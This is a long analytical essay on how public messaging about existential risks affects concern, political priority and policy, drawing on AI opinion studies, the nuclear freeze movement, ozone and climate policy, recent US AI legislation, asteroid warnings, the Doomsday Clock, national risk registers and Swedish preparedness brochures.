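A single reader could produce nearly all of these results. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 13% chance of causing human extinction, then reads a frightening article and raises her estimate to 20%. A researcher asks which message would make her write to her representative, and she picks one about her children because she can easily imagine a chatbot harming them. When a pollster asks for her two most important political issues, she names prices and health care. The article has changed her belief but not her priorities, and she has not yet acted.

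The studies by the Observatory and at Harvard measure changes in belief, and in some cases concern. Coleman and colleagues and the poll that Jain describes measure priority. The message test measures relative appeal, using a question about willingness to act, so a message can come last and still raise concern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People seem to worry about both to a similar extent, but find messages about jobs more compelling when they have to choose.

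The best message therefore depends on the campaign's goal. Someone who wants to recruit researchers or donors needs to affect a few people strongly, and the average score in a national sample is a poor guide to whether a message does that. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved many of the people who now work on AI safety. They regard those people as unusual. That is fair, but it doesn't count against using such warnings to recruit more people like them.

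The case for starting with jobs and children is stronger for mass politics. But voters worried about unemployment may ask for retraining or a jobs guarantee, and worried parents may want age limits on chatbots. These could be good policies, but none would stop a company from losing control of a powerful system. A campaign that hopes to reduce existential risk this way has to show how public demand for these policies would lead to rules that address that risk. In December 2025, Barten still thought majority support was unlikely for regulation aimed specifically at extinction rather than job loss.

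The evidence therefore supports the early steps in the Observatory's chain much better than the later ones. Articles and talks can raise people's estimates of the danger, at least briefly, and more Americans now think of AI when asked about extinction. There is very little evidence that these changes make people treat the danger as a leading political issue or act on it. Whether public opinion changes the law is a separate question.

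### One threat or several at once

None of these experiments compared a message about several threats with a message about one. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to inform the public about existential risk as a whole, since nearly all the recent evidence concerns AI.

The Center for AI Safety's statement, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, is the closest thing to a test of whether such comparisons increase agreement. In a 2023 poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. But both groups read the full sentence. To measure the effect of the comparison, researchers would have to show some people a version that mentioned only AI.

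Mentioning familiar risks such as nuclear war and pandemics might make extinction from AI seem less like science fiction. This would help if, as Elsey and Moss suggest, some people keep quiet about AI because they fear looking silly. But the comparison could also remind people of dangers they consider more urgent. In Elga and colleagues' budget experiment, people who saw several threats side by side spread money too evenly between them. A combined message might therefore raise support for acting on every threat without helping people see where money would do the most good.

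Campaigns about a single threat could also change which threats people fear most without making them more worried overall. Someone limited to three answers has to drop another threat to add AI. Georgiadis would have recorded this as a success even if the person now worried less about pandemics. Asking people to estimate the chance of extinction from any cause, as well as from AI, would show whether more concern about one threat came with less concern about another.

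Some research treats the threats as a group. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, an article from the University of British Columbia, describes a study that asked people about the end of the world and about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it perceived greater risk and supported more extreme action. A general belief about humanity's future may therefore affect how people respond to many separate dangers, which would support using a combined message. But this is a correlation, and such a belief may be much harder to change than someone's opinion of AI.

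The Oregon Research Institute (ORI) began a broader project in May 2025, with national surveys, focus groups and experiments on messages about human extinction and lesser global catastrophes. ORI's project description, *The End of the World*, says that existing research is sparse and that the project will be the first systematic study of the subject.

A useful experiment would randomly assign people to read about AI alone, nuclear war alone, both together or something unrelated. Researchers would ask about all the main threats and about political priorities, and repeat the questions a month later. They could also offer everyone a real petition and count the signatures. The sample would need to be much larger than the Observatory's. If 6% of people normally put AI among their two most important issues, a study would need about 1,200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting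 a rise to 9%. Four groups would need about 4,800 people, or more if some didn't return for the second survey.

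## Whether public concern leads to policies that reduce risk

A campaign that raises concern about a threat lowers the risk only if governments respond with a policy that works. Most political scientists who study the link between public opinion and policy think governments respond to the public on some issues, but they disagree about how often and about whose opinions influence policy.

### How often majorities get what they want

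Matsusaka (2025) found that American legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. Earlier studies that Matsusaka cites found that specific policies matched majority opinion only about half the time.

Tossing coins would also match policy to majority opinion half the time, but opinion may still have an effect. Suppose 55% of people in one state and 75% in another want a law, and only the second state passes it. Policy matches majority opinion in one of the two states, but the law passed where support was greater. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A bill with a 70% chance of clearing each of four stages, such as a committee, two chambers and a president, has only a 24% chance of becoming law.

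The best-known pessimistic result comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In 2014 they examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. In their model of influence on policy, which also included interest groups, the views of people at the 90th income percentile had a weight of 0.76, while the views of people on middle incomes had a weight of 0.03, which is practically zero.

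Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so these weights depend heavily on the few cases where they disagree. Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent, and in over a fifth of the trials it still estimated average citizens' influence as roughly zero. Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed in the real data, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did.

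This is good reason to doubt that ordinary people have no influence, but it doesn't mean that majorities usually get what they want. In the same data, changes that at least 80% of middle-income people wanted happened only 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes that had that much support among the affluent. A poll in which most people want stricter rules for AI is therefore weak evidence that they will get them.

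### Why salience matters more than agreement

Each voter has one vote to cover every issue, so politicians have to consider which issues could change how people vote. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 voters in a district favour a rule on AI safety and 300 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over the rule, a politician who backs the rule gains 7 votes and loses 30.

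Congress seems to take up the issues that worry voters. *Who Leads?* describes earlier research which found that when more Americans named the economy, health, the environment or foreign trade as the country's most important problem, Congress usually devoted a larger share of its hearings to that issue. Hearings don't always lead to laws, but an issue usually has to get onto the agenda before Congress passes a law on it.

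Some evidence links public concern to laws too. The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that American states were more likely to follow the majority on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* used newer data on seven health and immigration policies and found that the gap between opinion and policy had narrowed somewhat. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

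*Democracy's Denominator* examines hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and reaches a very different conclusion. It reports little or no relationship between opinion and policy, and a negative one on salient issues that attracted media attention. Most other studies start with the questions that pollsters chose to ask, which may make governments look more responsive than they are. However, an issue may stay in the news because the government is refusing to do what most people want, so the negative relationship doesn't show that media attention backfires.

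Companies have an advantage on issues that few people follow. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and would be worth $5 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain three times what the companies would lose, but each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon campaigning for $5. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this "quiet politics" and argues that business usually wins while an issue is obscure but loses much of its advantage when voters start paying attention.

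Two field experiments tested what influences legislators. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to be available to meet if the group described its members as donors. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole studied a campaign in which constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points. That is a large effect for a few phone calls, but rich companies had little reason to oppose this bill and would have much more reason to oppose strict rules on AI.

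Trippenbach and colleagues are more optimistic about campaigning. They cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. That is encouraging, but it is hard to estimate a success rate without knowing how many groups tried and failed.

### The nuclear freeze movement

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is probably the best test of whether mass pressure can reduce an existential risk. In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread fast, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states that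 held referendums. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

The movement didn't get the freeze it asked for. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. The Democrats adopted the proposal for the 1984 election, but President Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won easily. Large majorities agreed with the movement, but evidently too few people chose a candidate because of the issue.

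The pressure had smaller effects. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for immediate production of the MX, a large new missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement and called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon. They also noted that Congress had only delayed the funding. Congress later paid for 50 missiles, half as many as Reagan wanted.

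Reagan also changed his language. From April 1982 he said repeatedly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had seen the movement as a danger to weapons funding and to Reagan's re-election. McFarlane's account is unusually direct evidence that a campaign worried a government, though changing language is much easier than changing weapons policy.

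In Europe, protest was more clearly connected to a treaty. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner describes how West European leaders pressed a divided American administration in 1981 to resume talks on medium-range missiles. That November, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles on land. He did so partly in response to the protests, and some officials behind the proposal expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

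The Soviet Union did refuse, and the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, despite what The Nation calls the largest rallies in postwar European history. Four years later, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, agreed to a treaty very close to the zero option. The Nation gives the peace movement some of the credit for the treaty. Supporters of the missiles reply that deploying them gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Both sides may be partly right, but neither the protests nor the missiles had produced an agreement before Gorbachev took power.

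### A film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a film that made an issue more salient and mobilised the public. Surveys from the time provide stronger evidence for the increased salience than for the mobilisation.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening the film *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after it aired. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. The paper also examined messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprising change was that people rallied behind Reagan.

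For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. But they also felt less able to make a difference, and were less hopeful that they would survive a nuclear war or even want to.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes even among people who hadn't watched, probably because of the publicity beforehand. If so, interviews on the evening of the broadcast would have come too late to record the full change. The studies also measured different things, and a person can think about nuclear war more often without changing their mind about missiles. However, Schofield and Pavelchak had no comparison group that missed the publicity,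 so other news during those weeks may have caused part of the change.

Reagan saw the film before the public did. In a diary entry that Mental Floss quotes, he wrote that it left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The deployment in West Germany went ahead, at about the time of the broadcast according to Physics World's *The Day After 35 years later*. The film could strengthen support for either disarmament or deterrence, depending on the viewer.

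### Nuclear winter and Gorbachev

Research on nuclear winter divided people in the same way. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four other scientists warned in *Science* that a nuclear war could cause a global climatic catastrophe. According to Rueter and Kalil's *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, hawks took this as a reason to build missile defences and more limited nuclear options, while doves took it as a reason for arms control. NTI (2023) describes some American policymakers who found the implications too difficult to contemplate and thought this was reason enough to strengthen deterrence.

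The warning may have had more influence in Moscow. Gorbachev told Salon (2000) that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. He probably did not need a mass campaign to hear about it. American scientists, such as the physicist Frank von Hippel, had been discussing disarmament with senior Soviet scientists, including Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev. After Gorbachev took over in 1985, the Americans learned that these two were advising him. Von Hippel recalls in an interview that the Americans had hoped their contacts were influential but had not known (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021).

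Gorbachev was speaking long after the event, and he had other reasons to disarm, including the cost of the arms race. He also credited the peace movement, whose leaders he met often. American critics at the time thought Soviet officials promoted the idea of nuclear winter mainly to restrain American weapons programmes. Gorbachev's testimony is therefore good evidence that the scientists' warning mattered to him, but not that it was decisive.

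The science was also less settled than the first warnings suggested. In a Retro Report documentary, climate scientist Michael MacCracken recalls that more global models showed a milder effect than Sagan's. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) attributes the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics.

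The 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and another in 1991 cut long-range weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Most of this reduction came after the freeze movement faded. Public pressure helped start talks and made arms control popular enough for Reagan to pursue it, but the large cuts depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, whom American voters had no part in choosing.

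### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Before their government acted, Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and the United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978.

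Consumers, mainly in North America, gave up CFC sprays easily because shops already sold roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and other propellants were cheaper than CFCs. The CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners had no such replacement, and those uses kept growing. By the mid-1980s, world production of CFCs was back near its 1974 level.

Industry resisted further rules. DuPont, the largest producer, said the theory was unproven, and in 1980 American producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance to lobby against regulation. DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported international limits. By then, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and a lawsuit by an environmental group was pushing the American government towards new domestic rules. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors and create a market for substitutes that DuPont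 could develop.

Some of Reagan's advisers opposed a treaty, but he sided with the diplomats who wanted one, and they had a very strong economic case. Sunstein cites an official estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion, so it did not face the usual problem with global public goods, which is that acting alone costs a country more than it gains.

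Public concern mattered most in the 1970s, when it produced the aerosol ban, which gave American companies a reason to want similar rules abroad. By 1987 the scientific evidence, the prospect of substitutes and the choices of a few officials probably mattered more than public concern. It would be hard to show that voters demanded the treaty, since the negotiations concerned industrial chemicals that most people had never bought directly.

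### Why climate policy has been slower

People are more aware of climate change than of other existential risks, but awareness has not been enough to make it easy to solve. For a 2024 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 89% wanted their government to do more, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income.

People are less enthusiastic about particular costs. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned fuel tax increase after weeks of protests by drivers and others who felt they couldn't afford it. The protesters may well have also wanted a stable climate. CFCs were a small part of household spending, whereas fossil fuels heat homes, move goods and generate much of the world's electricity, and for decades the alternatives cost more.

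Governments faced the same difference in cost. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it benefits of only $12 billion. Later estimates of the damage from warming are much higher, but officials at the time had good reason to think that their country would lose by joining. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

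Producers of coal, oil and gas had far more to lose than DuPont did, and they could not simply switch to selling a substitute. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a limit on emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did pass large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, but policies that only one party supports are easier to reverse. No Republican voted for the subsidies, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of them ahead of schedule.

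Committed minorities have sometimes achieved more than broad agreement. The German Greens won 6.7% of the vote in 1998 but still joined a coalition government. In 2000 that government guaranteed high prices to producers of renewable electricity. German demand encouraged manufacturers to expand, above all in China, and solar power became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. In Britain, the campaign group Friends of the Earth got constituents to lobby their members of parliament for a climate law. The main parties were competing for environmentally minded voters at the time, and Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in 2008.

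In the German case, public concern led to lower emissions through several steps. Voters elected a small party, the party insisted on a subsidy, and the subsidy helped make solar panels cheap. Governments and companies that care little about the climate now buy the panels to save money. A campaign that makes a safer technology cheaper may therefore achieve more than one that only raises concern.

### AI policy in the states

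AI became a political issue quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Awareness of the extinction risk has grown since then, but few voters rank AI among their most important issues. Trippenbach and colleagues found in June 2025 that people in five countries considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that officials and organised interests will therefore largely decide policy.

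California's SB 1047, an early test, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Barten blames the bill's failure largely on low public awareness, arguing that people see little reason to solve a problem they haven't noticed.

That explanation only partly fits the bill's history. Both houses of the legislature passed it despite low public awareness, when about 15% of Americans named AI as an extinction risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress. He objected that it regulated models by their size, without considering whether people used them in risky settings. More public pressure might have changed his decision.

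Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The bill leaves out the audits and the shutdown requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it. Public awareness was also rising, but expert advice, a weaker bill and the support of a leading company are probably enough to explain why he signed.

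Lobbying also weakened New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After industry objected, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that lowered the limit to $1 million. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

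Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent annual audits of large developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped the same idea from its own law less than a year earlier.

The AI industry's clearest defeat came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. State officials from both parties, child safety groups and musicians had objected to the measure. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state with a large music industry, abandoned a compromise because it did not protect children and artists well enough. The vote kept open the possibility of state laws on catastrophic risk, but most senators were not motivated by concern about extinction.

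### Federal action in 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it does not create a licence. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

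Voters probably had little to do with the order. Concern about AI ending humanity had barely changed among conservatives since 2023, so a Republican administration faced no sudden demand from its supporters. Two months before the order, Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's ability to hack. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that national security officials were reacting to what the new models could do.

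Incidents have also prompted action under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

Congress has been slower. By 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three proposals, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

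| Proposal | What sets it apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | A revised version of an earlier bill | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A model could do harm inside the company before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

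The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing a loss of control, because it would let evaluators examine models before release and let the government slow development. An 18-month delay is long for a technology that changes this fast.

These proposals fit what research on salience would predict. Concern has risen enough for politicians to write bills, but there is no sign yet that voters will punish those who let the bills fail. In 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry set up Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Nobody has yet separated the effects of this money, constituents' concern and recent incidents on how members of Congress treat the three proposals.

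### The case for persuading officials directly

Some people who worry about existential risk would rather talk to officials and experts than to the public. A few well-placed people can act within months, whereas changing the priorities of millions of voters may take years. Officials can also handle technical details that are hard to explain in a campaign, such as which AI models need testing. And private discussions are less likely to make safety a partisan issue.

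Experts can influence policy without a mass public movement. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued for this in papers and in conversations with Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who had become Nixon's national security adviser. The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention three years later. There was some public anger about chemical weapons at the time, but no mass movement against biological ones.

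More recent examples come from AI policy. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so public alarm about chatbots can't have been the reason. Britain set up the first government institute for AI safety in 2023, when its voters cared far more about prices and health care.

In most of these cases, however, the government gave up fairly little by acting. Nixon's military advisers saw little use for biological weapons, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The chip controls hurt American companies, but they also served the aim of staying ahead of China. Officials are much harder to persuade when a measure would require their own country to give up an advantage.

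Personal access also depends partly on luck. Meselson happened to know Kissinger, and von Hippel's Soviet contacts were close to the next leader. A different president can also quickly undo the results. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety tests with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and few voters protested.

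Quiet agreements are also hard for outsiders to check. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose how its new arrangement worked. If officials tested models badly or favoured certain companies, voters and independent experts might not find out.

The strategies are also compatible. The Existential Risk Observatory both writes for newspapers and holds debates that members of parliament attend. Barten estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading outlets and ten smaller pieces, and that an event would cost about $20,000. Nobody has measured how much the articles or events change policy, so it is unclear which are better value.

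Persuading leaders directly has worked best when the measure was cheap, organised opposition was weak and the leader was willing to listen. Public pressure has been more useful for getting a neglected subject onto the agenda, or for pressing a simple demand against an industry, such as an end to CFC sprays. Incident reports and government testing are cheap enough that officials may adopt them with little public support. A halt to training dangerous models would cost companies billions of dollars, and generals might see it as giving China an advantage. Few officials would choose a halt on expert advice alone, and a president who did could keep it in place only if many voters cared about it.

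## Public warnings, published assessments and advice on preparing

Information can also reduce harm without a change in law or policy, by helping people judge a danger, prepare for it or cooperate against it. A family that follows advice to store water will cope better with a power cut. An astronomer in one country can follow an asteroid because colleagues in another have published its position.

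### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

The Torino scale rates the danger from an asteroid or comet from 0 to 10, based on both the chance of a collision and the energy it would release. Richard Binzel invented the scale, and astronomers adopted it in 1999. Ratings of 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain, and only a 10 means a worldwide catastrophe that could threaten civilisation.

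In December 2024 astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which later triggered the international warning network. The possible collision date was 22 December 2032, and the asteroid soon reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again* explained that it could wipe out a major city but was too small to end civilisation.

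On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth at 3.1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls this the highest probability NASA has recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day the figure fell to 1.5%. By 24 February it was 0.004%, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's final notice (IAWN, 2025).

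An invented example shows why the chance rose before it fell. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere on a line 1.27 million km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is on the line and is about 12,700 km across, so the chance of a collision is 1%. Better observations then shorten the line to 410,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid's course hasn't changed. The next observations will probably leave Earth off the line, and the chance will drop to almost zero.

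The European Space Agency similarly explained in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* that the probability rose at first because a growing share of the remaining possible orbits hit Earth. Observations from a large telescope in Chile then halved it. Binzel told Felton (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*, that whether the asteroid would hit Earth was already determined, but astronomers didn't know the answer yet.

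Many readers would have seen only the headlines, though, and a chance that "rises yet again" sounds like a growing danger. About 97 in every 100 warnings at the 3.1% level should end without an impact, and people who remember several of them as false alarms might ignore a real one. Astronomers had faced this problem before, and after the asteroid Apophis reached level 4 in 2004, they reworded the scale so that levels 2 to 4 describe objects "meriting attention by astronomers" instead of objects meriting concern.

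The agencies handled 2024 YR4 well. They published each new estimate, explained that the chance of impact would probably fall, and announced the end of the danger as openly as they had announced its beginning. It is less clear how well the public understood these messages, because news coverage doesn't show what people took from it.

### The Doomsday Clock

Unlike the Torino scale, which covers one kind of threat, the Doomsday Clock combines several in a single expert judgement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight on 27 January, the closest it has ever been. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board chooses the time after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change,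 AI and disinformation among the reasons for moving the clock four seconds closer.

The four-second change has no defined meaning, because the Clock gives no probability and no time period. For the same reason, no later event could show that a setting was wrong. Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War. It is now twelve times closer, but the board does not claim that the danger is twelve times greater. The Clock also did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which was over within two weeks.

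The psychologist Steven Pinker called the Clock a propaganda stunt in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) because it does not track any objective indicator. That is a bit harsh, since the *Bulletin* explains each setting and presents the Clock as a symbol, but the criticism is fair when the Clock is used to judge risk. Someone who hears "85 seconds" learns that a group of experts is very worried, but not which threat worries them most or what to do about it. If board members also published probability ranges for each threat, readers could see where the members disagreed and what had changed since the previous year.

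### What governments publish and what they leave out

Britain's National Risk Register gives probabilities. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the 2026 edition has 95 entries, each rated from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has the highest impact rating and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. A nationwide power failure is much less likely, but its impact would also be catastrophic.

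These figures help a hospital or a water company decide what to prepare for, but they probably reach few households. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is intended for people who work on risk and resilience, and the public can find advice on a separate website. There is little evidence about how many people outside that group read the register or act on it.

The register leaves out parts of the secret assessment it is based on. For the 2023 edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* page said officials had left out information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 guide says that "some highly sensitive areas" do not appear. Its examples of conflict include a conventional attack on the British mainland and a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies, but not a nuclear war involving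 either. The guide doesn't make clear whether officials consider such a war too secret to list or too unlikely.

Public information about AI has a similar gap. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses AI separately from pandemics, so readers can't compare the two risks. A minister told Parliament that the technology department keeps another register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The public register doesn't show how likely officials think those scenarios are.

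Other governments have published less. In *Flying Blind*, Sargent (2018) complained on behalf of an American campaign group that a national risk assessment completed in 2015 was still secret more than two years later. Secrecy can be justified when details would help an attacker, but a broad range for the likelihood of a pandemic or an eruption would be unlikely to help one.

### A brochure for every Swedish household

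Sweden gives advice directly to everyone. Its civil contingencies agency, MSB, began posting 5.2 million copies of the brochure *In case of crisis or war* on 18 November 2024, according to MSB's *Snart landar broschyren Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024). It was the fifth such brochure since the Second World War. Swedish authorities recommend that households keep enough food and water for a week.

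The agency then surveyed about 2,000 people aged 16 and over and compared some answers with a survey from before the mailing. MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025) reports that 64% had taken in the brochure's content. The share who knew where to find advice on preparing rose from 58% to 68%, and the share who planned to improve their own preparations rose from 57% to 63%. The six-point rise in plans is modest, and news about the war in Ukraine may have contributed to it. It also doesn't show how many people went on to prepare.

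A larger survey a year later, Origo Group's *Hemberedskap 2025* (2025), found that 61% of its 8,108 respondents had food for a week or more, but only 36% had enough to drink. Only 48% knew that the authorities recommend a week's supply. The figure for drinks is probably the better sign of whether people follow the advice, because many kitchens contain a week of pasta and frozen food anyway, while few people store water unless someone has suggested it. Nobody asked the same questions before the mailing, so even the 36% can't be credited to the brochure.

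Such advice may frighten people. In the agency's survey, 39% said they had felt worried when the 2024 brochure arrived, up from 24% for the previous one in 2018. The agency attributed the increase to the worsening security situation. For *Staten som kommunikatör*, Brommesson and Bengtsson (2019) surveyed the same people just before the 2018 campaign and again two weeks after it. Afterwards, people held citizens and others more responsible for preparedness. They were not more afraid in general, though they were more afraid of severe power cuts and of attempts to destabilise democracy. Together, the surveys suggest that people can feel worried when a brochure arrives without becoming more afraid in general.

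More seriously, *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider* (2024), a Swedish study of public engagement, found that people already best placed to manage without help were the most engaged. In the Origo survey, homeowners and university graduates also held larger stocks than tenants and people with less education. A brochure can therefore raise average preparedness while missing the households that most need it. Those households may still benefit indirectly, since emergency services would have fewer people to look after, but free water containers might help them more than another leaflet.

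### Trust and admitting uncertainty

People are unlikely to follow advice from someone they don't believe. Engagement with Swedish preparedness campaigns varies with trust in other people and in the authorities, according to Örebro University's *Household preparedness campaigns during times of uncertainty engage*. Brommesson and Bengtsson found that the 2018 brochure did not change how much people trusted the authorities, so a government that lacks public trust probably can't build it by mailing out preparedness advice.

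Researchers could study this on a much larger scale during Covid-19, because many governments asked for similar sacrifices at about the same time. The economists Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov compared European regions using phone location data, which record what people did. When lockdowns began in March 2020, people cut non-essential trips more in regions where trust in politicians had been higher before the crisis. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* covered 177 countries and territories and found fewer infections where people had more trust in their government and in one another. Existing scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict infections. These findings are correlations, and trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

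Officials often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks and said they did not work for ordinary people. Five weeks later the government recommended face coverings. The first message was partly meant to save masks for hospitals. Officials could have said so, and could have added that the evidence was incomplete and the advice might change.

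Experiments give some support for openness. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. Clear information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make them more willing, and it lowered trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range for a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while saying in words that it was uncertain reduced trust more.

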